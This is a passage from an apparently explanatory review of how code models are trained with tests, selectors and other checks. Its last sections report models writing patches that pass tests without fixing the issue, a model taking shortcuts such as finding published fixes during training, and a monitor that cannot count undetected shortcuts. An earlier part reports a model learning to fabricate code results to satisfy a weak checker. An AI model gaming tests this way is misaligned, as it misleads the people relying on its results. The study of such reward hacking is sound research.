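| ZeroCoder with B4(5,3) | 36.3 | 68.4 | 20.1 |
| ZeroCoder with B4(4,3) | 39.8 | 75.2 | 20.1 |

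The numbers after B4 appear to be powers of ten, so B4(4,3) has β = 10,000 and α_xy = 1,000.

Training only the coder made the model worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests were too weak to separate correct programs from plausible wrong ones. Wrong tests may also have mattered, because in these two runs a program had to pass every test to earn a reward. On MBPP, 69% of the untrained model's tests were right. At that rate, if errors are independent, all the tests in a set of five are right only 16% of the time, and in every other case no correct program can earn the reward.

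Unlike these runs, ZeroCoder trains the tester and uses a selector that tolerates wrong tests. Fan and colleagues credit the improvement to training the tester, but they don't report a run with a selector and an untrained tester, which would separate the two effects.

The coder improved most with B4(4,3), even though the share of correct tests fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. Over the same training, the share of altered programs that the tests caught more than tripled. A selector can work despite some wrong tests if the correct ones expose enough bugs, as the bound for MaxPass also implies.

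### Choosing a selector without labels

The gain ranges from 0.4 points with MaxPass to 5.1 with B4(4,3), but a user needs trusted tests to find out which selector works best. Without them, the best result is not a fair estimate of what the user could expect. The ranking also differs between models. CodeT came first on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tied for first on Qwen3-4B. A user who had chosen CodeT in advance would have gained 1.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model.

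Chance also affects the comparison. APPS problems come in three levels of difficulty, and each level counts for a sixth of the code average. The easiest and hardest levels have only 60 problems each, so one more correct answer adds 1.7 points to that level's score and almost 0.3 to the average. Scores on larger sets also vary a lot. The two versions of B4 differ in only one prior value, but they scored 31.1% and 21.1% on the middle level of APPS, which has 180 problems. That difference accounts for about half of the 3.5-point gap between their code averages.

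### Selector drift

The MaxPass selector needs reliable tests, while the CodeT selector needs enough correct programs to form a strong group. Training changes how reliable the programs and tests are, so a selector that works well at the start may work less well later. Fan and colleagues call this loss of accuracy selector drift.

To measure it, they checked at several points in training what share of the selected programs for 300 training problems failed the official tests. With fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose, even as the model improved at programming overall. Without labels, there would be no warning of this, because the selector always picks some group and training continues to reward it.

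Their remedy, Dynamic B4 (DyB4), uses ten labelled problems, each with a reference solution and trusted tests. Before every training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems. B4 then chooses programs under each of 80 combinations of its two priors, and training uses the combination whose choices pass the trusted tests most often. Ten problems allow only eleven possible success counts, so many of the 80 combinations must tie, but sets of 50 or 100 labelled problems gave similar results.

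The ten problems also supply true rewards during training. To make the comparison fair, Fan and colleagues used the same ten problems for rewards with the fixed selectors, but did not use them to adjust the priors. The table shows the averages for code.

| Model | Untrained | Fixed selectors, with ten labelled problems | DyB4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 18.8 to 19.7 | 21.1 |
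| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 32.5 to 33.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 35.0 to 37.4 | 42.2 |

DyB4 came first on all three models, which is better evidence for it than the size of its lead on any one model. With the fixed selector B4(4,3), the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 without labels and 37.1 with ten labelled problems. A few true rewards are unlikely to have done that much harm, so this 2.7-point difference is probably mostly chance. DyB4's lead over the best label-free run is smaller, at 2.4 points.

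The mutation reward made a larger difference. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.3 with DyB4, barely above its untrained score of 34.7. The two smaller models lost 1.9 and 2.5 points. Making and running the altered copies for this reward took 36% of the computing time in each training step. Running programs to fill in the passing matrix took another 48%, and adjusting the priors took only 2%.

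### How close ZeroCoder comes to true tests

For comparison, Fan and colleagues ran the same kind of training with reference solutions and trusted tests for every problem. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.2, a gain of 8.5 points. DyB4 achieved 88% of that gain, the best label-free run 60%, and the label-free run with CodeT 19%.

The gaps were smaller on the other models. Training with trusted tests brought Qwen3-4B to 35.4, compared with 35.8 for DyB4, and the smallest model to 21.6, compared with 21.1 for DyB4. The claim that ZeroCoder nearly matches training with true tests therefore depends mainly on DyB4, which is not label-free. However, DyB4 needs only ten reference solutions with tests, which are much easier to obtain than a thousand.

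### Testers that learn from trusted answers

Other methods also train a coder and a tester together but use trusted answers for every training problem:

| Method | Reference solutions | Trusted tests | What determines the coder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCoder, fixed selector | None | None | The selector's choice |
| ZeroCoder, DyB4 | Ten problems | Ten problems | The selector's choice, and trusted tests on the ten problems |
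| CURE | None | Every problem | Trusted tests |
| Code-A1 | Every problem | None in the rewards | Generated tests, with outputs from the reference solution |
| Two-stage training | Every problem | Every problem | Trusted tests |

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced CURE, which uses trusted tests to compute the rewards for both its coder and its tester. The coder's reward is the number of trusted tests that its program passes. The trusted tests also label each program as correct or wrong, and the tester's reward depends on those labels. In their survey of test generation, Liang and colleagues warn against mistaking CURE for a label-free method, which is easy to do because it needs no reference solutions.

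In effect, a test that every correct program passes earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. A test that some correct program fails loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. This assumes that the product in the published formula covers only the correct programs. In the largest-sum example, tests 3 and 4 would earn 3 points each, tests 1 and 2 would earn none, and test 5 would lose 3. Unlike in ZeroCoder, test 5 can't gain from the bug being common, because the labels come from outside the matrix.

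### Two-stage test training

A useful test must be correct and catch a bug, and a model that is weak at testing rarely writes tests that do both. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues required both from the start, a model with 1.5 billion parameters received almost no rewards for long periods. They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, a test gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces the output that the test predicts. In the second, which begins when about 75% of the tests are correct, a particular wrong program that the model recently wrote must also fail the test. Tests copied from the examples in the problem statement get no reward in either stage.

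Each stage changes one of the two quantities in the bound for MaxPass. The first reduces α, the share of wrong tests, and the second raises δ, the share of tests that catch wrong programs.

A single model writes both programs and tests, but only the dataset's trusted tests determine the rewards for its programs. A wrong generated test therefore can't distort those rewards. After training, the generated tests help choose among sampled programs.

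DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved in both roles. Its single-sample accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 28.6% to 37.0%. When it used its own tests, without public tests, to choose among 32 programs, the share of problems it solved rose from 43.0% to 48.8%. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, training only the coder raised single-sample accuracy but made the model's tests little more useful for choosing programs.

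Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a reference solution limits where their method can be used. They suggest checking tests by consistency instead, but this would bring back the problem of shared errors.

### Coder and tester as opponents

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models, a coder and a tester, against each other. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass more tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when those programs fail. The tester sees each program before writing tests for it, so it can look for that program's weak points. Letting the tester see the program would be risky if a single model played both roles, because the model could write easy tests to collect the coder's reward.

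A tester with this incentive could also earn reward by predicting impossible outputs. Code-A1 prevents this by running every generated input on the reference solution and replacing any wrong prediction with the true output. It also discards repeated tests and inputs that crash the reference solution. Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its original tests were valid, and the other half on how hard the tests are for the coder.

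Code-A1 also keeps a list of tests that earlier programs failed, called the Mistake Book. New programs must pass these as well as the latest tests, which discourages the coder from bringing back old bugs. Code-A1 removes a test from the list once later programs have passed it often enough.

In one example, the task was to find all the different sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program sometimes returned the same set twice, but it passed all the human-written tests. After training, the tester wrote inputs with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose the bug.

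The table gives average accuracy on three programming benchmarks, with 32 samples per problem. In the self-play runs, the same model writes the programs and the tests, but it does not see the programs when it writes the tests.

| Model | Untrained | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
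| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but it beat human-written tests by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, and Wang, Yan and colleagues report no repeat runs. The method saves the work of writing tests, but it still needs a reference solution for each of its 9,688 training problems.

Two further runs with the smallest model changed how the tests were generated. When the tester was not given the coder's program, the coder's average fell from 57.0 to 55.0. When the tester chose only the inputs and the reference solution supplied all the outputs, the average was 56.6. With a reference solution available, the coder therefore gained mainly from well-chosen inputs and little from the tester's predicted outputs.

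## Tests with trusted answers and other outside checks

A test whose answer comes from outside the model can fail every program in a group, which a vote can't do. Suppose 15 of 16 programs for the largest-sum task have the common bug and print 0 for −3, −1, −2, while the other prints the correct answer, −1. The correct program gets an advantage of −3.87 if the reward comes from a vote on that input, and +3.87 if it comes from a trusted test that expects −1.

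### What a pass and a failure prove

If the expected output is right and no other output is acceptable, a program that fails a test must be wrong, but one that passes is only shown to be right on that input. Wrong programs can therefore pass an incomplete suite of correct tests, while correct programs never fail it. For example, the largest-sum bug shows only when every number is negative, so the buggy program would pass a thousand tests that each include at least one positive number.

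Tests also need a source of expected outputs. Liang and colleagues point out that running a reference program gives the right output only if the program is right. If someone writes a function's description from its buggy code, tests based on that description can also have wrong expected outputs.

Real suites have errors of both kinds. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of errors in verifiable rewards, describes them with two rates. Let a be the share of wrong programs that pass and b the share of correct programs that fail. If the errors are random, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the fraction of the training signal that remains as

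J = 1 − a − b

A test suite that passes 30% of wrong programs and fails 10% of correct ones keeps 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 60% of the signal. When both error rates equal ε, the fraction kept is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as in the earlier experiment with random flips.

Unlike random errors, errors in a test suite repeat, because the same wrong program passes every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add decimal numbers and built repeatable errors into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker failed correct answers because of their format, training only slowed, as it did with random errors. When it passed answers that were merely close to correct, accuracy leveled off too low, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed.

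In another experiment, the checker passed any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which outcome would occur. The trigger words are artificial, but training can also reinforce a bug that always passes a weak test suite.

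### How many wrong programs pass

Common test collections pass many programs that are wrong or too slow. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. Of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests, 46% give correct outputs but are too slow for the original contest's tests.

HardTests is a larger collection, with 26,600 problems. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote ten inputs directly, along with programs that generate more. Some of these programs produce large random inputs, and others aim to break particular flawed solutions. The outputs came from up to eight human-written solutions already known to be correct. The method still relied on agreement, because two of these solutions had to give the same outputs on more than 90% of the inputs.

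The table shows what percentage of passing programs were correct, according to official tests or the contest site's verdict. The averages cover four difficulty levels.

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest level | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 10.8 | 84.7 | 57.7 |
| TACO | 61.0 | 17.8 | 87.8 | 63.3 |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4 | 8.0 | 80.9 | 47.3 |
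| HardTests, all inputs | 79.2 | 55.9 | 93.2 | 82.4 |

The figures depend on the model as well as the tests, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs that might pass the tests. Small inputs also don't expose slow programs, and 30% of the three tested models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 15% of wrong human submissions.

The third row also matters for the consensus score, which relies on the same kind of input. More than half of the smaller model's passing programs were wrong even when the expected outputs came from correct programs, so trusted outputs can't make up for weak inputs.

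### Whether better tests train better models

To measure the effect on training, He, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. They measured accuracy on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training tests | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

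Each problem counts for almost one percentage point, so HardTests' gain in pass@1 is about one problem. Its gain in pass@10 is about nine problems, which is more convincing, although each figure comes from a single run.

A later and more careful experiment found almost no effect. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) published the design and main hypotheses before collecting data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 basic Python problems from MBPP, five times with the original test suite, which has about three tests per problem, and five times with a replacement that has about 105. After 400 steps, the models trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had no measurable effect on ability.

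Training did not cause the mistakes in the wrong programs that earned rewards. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and their share of the rewards stayed flat. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and confirmed that 48% of them were wrong. Many of the others failed because of errors in the suite itself, such as invalid inputs or incorrect expected outputs.

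The two experiments differ in difficulty, which may explain much of the disagreement. On contest problems, programs can more easily be subtly wrong or too slow. On MBPP, training with either suite added only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new problems, so there was little gain for the weak tests to reduce.

Added tests can also fail correct programs. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), new tests cut wrong passes from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.5%. If the first pair of figures are shares of all wrong programs, J goes from 0.80 to 0.78, so the signal is no stronger overall. The new tests may still be worthwhile, because in the arithmetic experiments failing correct answers only delayed learning, while passing wrong ones could stop or reverse it.

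Choosing tests by the bugs they catch gets more out of each one. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) groups tests by which faulty programs fail them and chooses a set that covers different kinds of error. A user with a small and a large suite can find the small suite's weak spots before training, with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the small suite but failed the large one. Problems with higher counts tended to be those where wrong programs later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80).

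### Test-time curricula

A model can also benefit from trusted tests when its target problems have none, by practising on similar problems that do. Hübotter and colleagues call the set of practice problems a test-time curriculum. Their method works as follows:

1. The model turns each target problem, and each of about 265,000 training tasks, into a vector that represents its content.
2. A selection method called SIFT picks around 1,000 tasks that are relevant to the targets but different from each other.
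3. The model makes 16 attempts at each selected task, and the task's own tests or answer key determine the rewards.
4. GRPO updates the model, with no penalty for drifting from its starting point.

SIFT also considers variety when choosing problems, because choosing only the closest matches could fill the curriculum with near copies of one exercise. Selection uses the text of the target problems but not their answers. Some of the coding tasks come from APPS, CodeContests and TACO, whose tests pass many wrong programs, though Hübotter and colleagues removed tasks with fewer than five tests.

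The table compares this method with training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 tasks chosen at random. The figures are single-sample accuracy in non-thinking mode, as percentages.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Random tasks | Selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 20.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| CodeElo | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |

Much of the gain comes from practice with trusted tests of any kind, and selection adds 5.5 to 6.7 points on the first two benchmarks. Selection has only a small advantage on LiveCodeBench, where training Qwen3-8B-Base on the random tasks worked slightly better. On CodeElo, the chance of solving a problem in eight attempts rose from 28% to 43%. By contrast, Launer and colleagues' training on agreement lowered the chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts.

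These figures are the highest smoothed accuracies reached during training, so choosing when to stop relied on the benchmark's answers. Hübotter and colleagues also found that the standard evaluation software had included some hidden tests as examples in the Codeforces and CodeElo prompts. A model could pass by handling each listed case separately, so they removed all the examples from these prompts.

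Hübotter and colleagues compared curricula with majority-vote training only in mathematics and science. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.2% in mathematics with a curriculum and 52.6% with majority-vote rewards. The stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did better with voting, averaging 69.5% compared with 64.8% for the curriculum. They suggest that this model had less left to learn from the fixed collection of tasks. A curriculum followed by voting did better than voting alone. The main drawback of a curriculum is that the trained models did much worse on tasks unrelated to their targets.

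### Checks without a full expected output

Some checks can fail a program even when nobody knows the full correct output. The weakest come from compilers, which reject code that breaks the language's rules, and type checkers, which catch mistakes such as adding a number to a piece of text. *SLMFix* (2025) describes earlier methods that train models on compiler feedback, without tests, so that more of their code compiles. Compiler feedback can also make a test-based reward more detailed. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) notes that code that can't be parsed and code that fails every test normally both score zero, but compiler messages distinguish the two.

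Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, rewards agents that edit code in many steps. The reward for each step depends partly on how the edit changes the list of reported errors. But a program that prints 0 for every input can compile without errors, so compiler rewards can teach a model to write valid code but not which valid program solves the problem. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards on execution whenever a trusted check exists.

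A property is a condition that every correct output must meet. In a sorting task, one property is that the output must be in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 3, a program that drops duplicates prints 1, 3 instead of 1, 3, 3. Its output is in ascending order, so the wrong program passes. It fails a second property, which requires the output to contain each number as many times as the input does.

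Checking these two properties can still miss a requirement. Liang and colleagues describe a function that must return a sorted list without changing the original. A function that sorts the original list in place and returns it passes both checks. They also warn against tests that are too strict. If two items have the same sorting key, either may come first unless the task specifies otherwise, so a test that requires one order can fail a correct function. Well-chosen properties are particularly useful for tasks with several correct outputs, where voting can reward the wrong programs.

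A metamorphic relation connects a program's outputs on two related inputs. Reversing a list doesn't change its largest sum of consecutive numbers, so a correct program prints the same number for −3, −1, −2 and −2, −1, −3. The buggy program prints 0 both times and passes. So does a program that prints 0 for every list, which makes this relation a poor reward on its own, because a constant output is easy to learn. A property check would catch the bug, because the output must be the sum of one or more consecutive numbers in the list, and no such sum in −3, −1, −2 equals 0.

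When programmers change existing software, the old version can supply the expected outputs for behaviour that should stay the same. It can't supply them for a new feature, and any bug in the old version becomes part of the expected behaviour. In Liang and colleagues' sorting example, if the old function rearranges the original list, a test based on it would preserve that fault.

A formal proof is the strongest of these checks because it covers every possible input. The model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a precise specification, and software checks each step. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the software only has to check the proof it is given, not decide for every program whether it meets its specification. The weak point is the specification, which can omit requirements. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending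 order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it and can easily be proved to do so.

### Adding executed checks to a vote

An outside check can also correct a majority vote without replacing it. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of TTRL for mathematics called T3RL. A second language model, the verifier, turns each sampled solution into a short Python program. If running the program gives the same answer as the solution, that solution counts as verified. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest total:

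total = unverified votes + ω × verified votes

In the best setting, the weight ω is 5, so a verified vote counts as five votes. If a wrong answer has five unverified votes and the correct answer has two unverified votes and one verified vote, the correct answer wins by 7 (2 + 5) to 5. If the verifier also approved one of the wrong solutions, the wrong answer would win by 9 (4 + 5) to 7.

T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with TTRL and 20.8% with T3RL, an average difference of 1.5 problems out of 30. The model scored 18.3% when the verifier judged answers without running code, so execution accounts for about half of the gain. It scored 16.7% when it served as its own verifier. For Qwen3-4B, though, self-verification did almost as well as the separate verifier.

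The check is only partly independent, because a language model writes the code. Running the code can expose an arithmetic error, but if the solution starts from the wrong equation and the verifier copies it, the program confirms the wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifier was right only 73% of the time. Counting only verified solutions was less reliable than giving them extra weight, and with a very weak verifier the labels became less stable than under a plain vote.

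Liao and colleagues got a much larger gain from a more exact check when they trained a small model on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, which the automated solver Z3 then checked. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with this check, whereas majority-vote training lowered it to 48.6%.

### Training on software repositories

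Contest programs read an input and print an output. Software in a repository may also write files, change a database or contact other services, so comparing printed outputs misses much of what a change does. Most repository-level training tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model is given a description of a problem, called an issue, and works as an agent, reading files and running commands to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch earns a reward if hidden tests for the fix now pass and older tests still pass.

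Task collections usually check only that the original code fails these tests and the human programmer's fix passes them, not whether other correct fixes would pass. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated this for SWE-Gym, a widely used collection. Two AI systems looked for test conditions that the issue didn't justify, wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, a reasonable fix failed at least one test.

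In one task, the issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature but gave no wording, while the hidden test required the original programmer's exact sentence, so training rewards guessing that sentence. In another task, the untrained model failed all eight attempts, but it passed seven of eight after the researchers added one sentence stating the missing requirement.

Faulty tests of this kind are most common on tasks that seem too hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, they affected 74% of those the untrained model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. The unsolved tasks did almost no harm, because GRPO makes no update when every attempt fails. Dropping them, a common remedy, therefore helps little. It leaves in the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which supplied about a fifth of the groups that changed the model.

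Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks from other repositories, averaged over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
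| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones, although individual runs varied by one to four points. The audit removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. The extra tests in the last row were meant to catch wrong patches, which made up about a quarter of the patches that passed the audited tasks. They caught a quarter of these wrong patches and made no detectable difference to the scores. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores can't show whether the model now writes fewer of them.

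*Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened the tests on a larger scale, with 4,889 tasks in each training run. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, it reports better results on new tasks, but from single runs. The paper also warns against comparing training rewards between runs with different tests, because stricter tests lower the reward even for identical patches.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an audit that requires fewer resources. An AI judge explores each task and removes those whose instructions are unclear or whose tests don't match the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

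Imperfect tests can still produce a useful agent. SWE-agent-LM-32B's developers fine-tuned it only on solutions that passed the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 of those solutions, and an AI review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. The trained agent still solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The error rate is far lower than the quarter that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found, partly because Rajan counted only errors on cases that the issue describes, while they counted damage to other behaviour.

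Rajan also tested whether a language model can repair weak suites. The correct fix failed 62% of the new tests the model wrote. A known fix is therefore useful even when its tests are poor, because running each new test on it exposes most of the bad ones.

### Passing tests without doing the task

A capable model may pass tests without really solving the problem. To measure how often this is possible, Rajan asked models to write patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the issue. An attempt succeeded if the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the true fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected a case stated in the issue on only 21.8% of the tasks. The same tests therefore became less trustworthy as the model improved, although these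 figures don't measure how often a model would write such patches unprompted.

The Qwen Team measured a model's unprompted behaviour during reinforcement learning, using a monitor to check each attempt for shortcuts, such as finding the published fix instead of working one out. Across three benchmarks, 40.2% of attempts passed the tests without triggering the monitor and 28.6% passed but triggered it, so about four in ten passes were suspect.

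The Qwen Team then penalised flagged behaviour during training and kept updating the monitor as new shortcuts appeared. Suspect passes fell to 0.6% of attempts, and clean passes rose to 60.5%. The overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a team that looked only at test results would have preferred the model that took shortcuts. But the same monitor was used to set the penalties and count the suspect passes, so a pass that used an undetected shortcut would have counted as clean.
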